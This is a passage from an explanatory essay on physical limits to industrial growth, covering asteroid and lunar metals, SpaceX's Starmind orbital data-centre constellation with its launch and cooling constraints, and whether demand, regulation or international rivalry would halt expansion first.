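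Profitable asteroid platinum would not show that the Earth was short of metal. At $50,000 per kilogram, the 360 tonnes of platinum and palladium that mines produce each year would sell for only $18 billion. An expansion might need far more of both metals, but it could also use electrolysers that need neither metal.

### Metal that stays in space

Asteroid iron could never compete on Earth with steel made there, which sells for less than a dollar per kilogram. For a factory already in space, though, the alternative is metal launched from Earth. In the Starship row, asteroid iron costs $5.30 per kilogram where it is mined, while bringing steel to the same place from Earth would cost about $3,800 per kilogram. The most common metals are therefore the first ones worth mining for use in space.

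*Project CERES* values water in the same way. It estimates that water produced at Ceres would be worth $630 to $6,300 per kilogram as propellant, which is what delivery from Earth would cost at launch prices of $100 to $1,000 per kilogram. Refuelling there would cut the launch mass needed for each delivery by 61%. Lower launch prices would make the mining equipment less expensive to deliver but the water less valuable, since customers could bring their own for less.

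*Asteroid Mining to Sustain a Mars Colony* (2026) also proposes using the metal away from Earth. Its target asteroids are rich in metal, at least 500 metres wide, and reachable from Mars with a velocity change of no more than 6.4 kilometres per second. The ship could not carry enough fuel for the return trip, so before it could deliver any metal to Mars, it would also have to mine a second, carbon-rich asteroid to make propellant.

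The Moon is closer, and its soil contains plenty of silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen but very little copper. At a launch price of $600 per kilogram, copper from Earth would cost about $610 per kilogram in low orbit, compared with $24,000 for copper mined on an asteroid in the same row of the table. An industry in space would therefore probably mine common metals locally and import scarce ones from Earth for a long time, which would add to the demand for copper ore.

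### Data centres in orbit

Companies are already planning to move some industry into space for reasons other than metal shortages. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites in a project called Starmind. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, presents the project as a way around the physical and regulatory limits on data centres on the ground. UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists electricity, land and cooling water among the resources AI companies now compete for. It also reports that Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 computing satellites and that Google put an experimental one into orbit in October.

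A satellite above the atmosphere can receive about 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre almost continuously, nearly seven times the average at a sunny site on the ground. It needs neither long power lines nor batteries for the night. According to the data-centre company Introl, SpaceX projected in a filing that a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of computing. That is 10 grams per watt, including the computers, compared with 49 grams for Binder's power system on the ground. If SpaceX could achieve this, moving into orbit would save metal as well as land. The satellites would take about 40 days to generate as much energy as their rocket fuel contained.

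Getting rid of heat is harder, because space has no air or water to carry it away and a satellite can only radiate it. Jaime and Bass (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX orbital data centers approved by FCC*, quote Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, as saying that "dissipating heat in space is actually quite hard". A radiator at 60°C gives off about 1,250 watts per square metre, counting both sides. A Starmind satellite would use 175 kilowatts on average, according to Heffernan (2026) in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, so it would need at least 140 square metres of radiator. That is large but possible for a satellite more than 70 metres long.

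Launch capacity and cost are bigger obstacles. Launching a million tonnes a year would take about 6,700 full Starship flights. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 a year, according to *Starmind* (Canales, 2026). At SpaceX's projected weight, the 145 flights could add about 2 gigawatts of computing annually. Canales reviewed four independent cost models, which put the cost of computing in orbit at one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales used to work for Viasat, which asked the FCC to reject the application, but the launch figures don't depend on Canales's opinion.

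The first legal deadline is also easy to meet, since SpaceX needs only one working satellite by November 2033. The company hopes to start launching in the third quarter of 2027 and has until November 2040 to finish. Its filing, quoted in Fortune (2026), calls the constellation "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses its star's whole output. World energy use would have to double 44 times to reach that level. The full million satellites would use 175 gigawatts, about three times as much as all data centres used in 2025 but only 1% of the world's energy use.

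Starmind is better evidence of why industry might move to space than of when. It shows that limits on power and land can lead a company to consider orbit while metals are still cheap. Computing is also the easiest industry to move, because its product weighs nothing and can return to Earth by radio or laser, whereas a smelter in orbit would need its ore launched from Earth and its metal shipped back.

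Collecting solar power in space and beaming it to factories on Earth would free land, but the energy would still end up as heat on the ground, just like energy from a reactor. To avoid the heat limit, industry would have to use the energy in space too. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power in space could raise energy capture another billionfold beyond what the Earth allows, or about 30 more doublings.

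### What could stop growth first

An expansion might never reach any of these limits. Davidson and colleagues warn that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physical limits do. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works at Blue Origin, call solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if AI's energy use keeps growing. But they describe how that growth could slow, because AI services would be less profitable if electricity were expensive, and more efficient computers would use less electricity.

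Demand might also level off once people have enough. Americans use energy at a rate of about 9 kilowatts per person. Giving everyone in the world that much would take about two doublings of world energy use, and giving everyone ten times as much would take between five and six. If growth served only household demand, it could well end before panels covered a tenth of the land. Demand for computing or weapons has no such stopping point, because how much one company or country wants depends on how much its rivals have.

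Laws could set a lower limit than either physics or demand. Governments already keep industry out of places they value. For example, the treaty ban on mining in Antarctica has held since 1998. A rule that reserved 90% of ice-free land for other uses would stop the growth of solar power on land after 4.9 doublings, however much metal remained.

Strict rules on Earth could also drive industry into space instead of stopping it. SpaceX applied for a licence for its Starmind satellites on 30 January 2026 and received it less than ten months later, while the Resolution copper mine in Arizona is still waiting for permits decades after its discovery. According to Mediasat, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, sees the lack of neighbours who might object as one of orbit's advantages. Projects in orbit do draw objections, but these have had less success so far. The American Astronomical Society asked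 the FCC to refuse the Starmind licence because so many bright satellites would interfere with astronomy, but the FCC granted it without an environmental review.

The main argument against relying on restraint is that rivalry between countries would make a low-growth policy unstable, as Binder argues in his interview with Forethought. A country that stopped expanding alone would soon be far weaker than one that kept doubling its industry, so every government has a reason to continue.

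The argument is weaker for land than for heat. A country that ignored the rules could cover only its own territory with solar panels, so it would run out of land after a few more doublings unless it took another country's land or built at sea or in orbit. Waste heat spreads around the whole planet, so a country that built reactors without limit would keep all the electricity but share the warming with everyone else. Keeping heat within a safe limit would therefore require an international agreement, and governments would have only a few years to reach one if energy use doubled every year.
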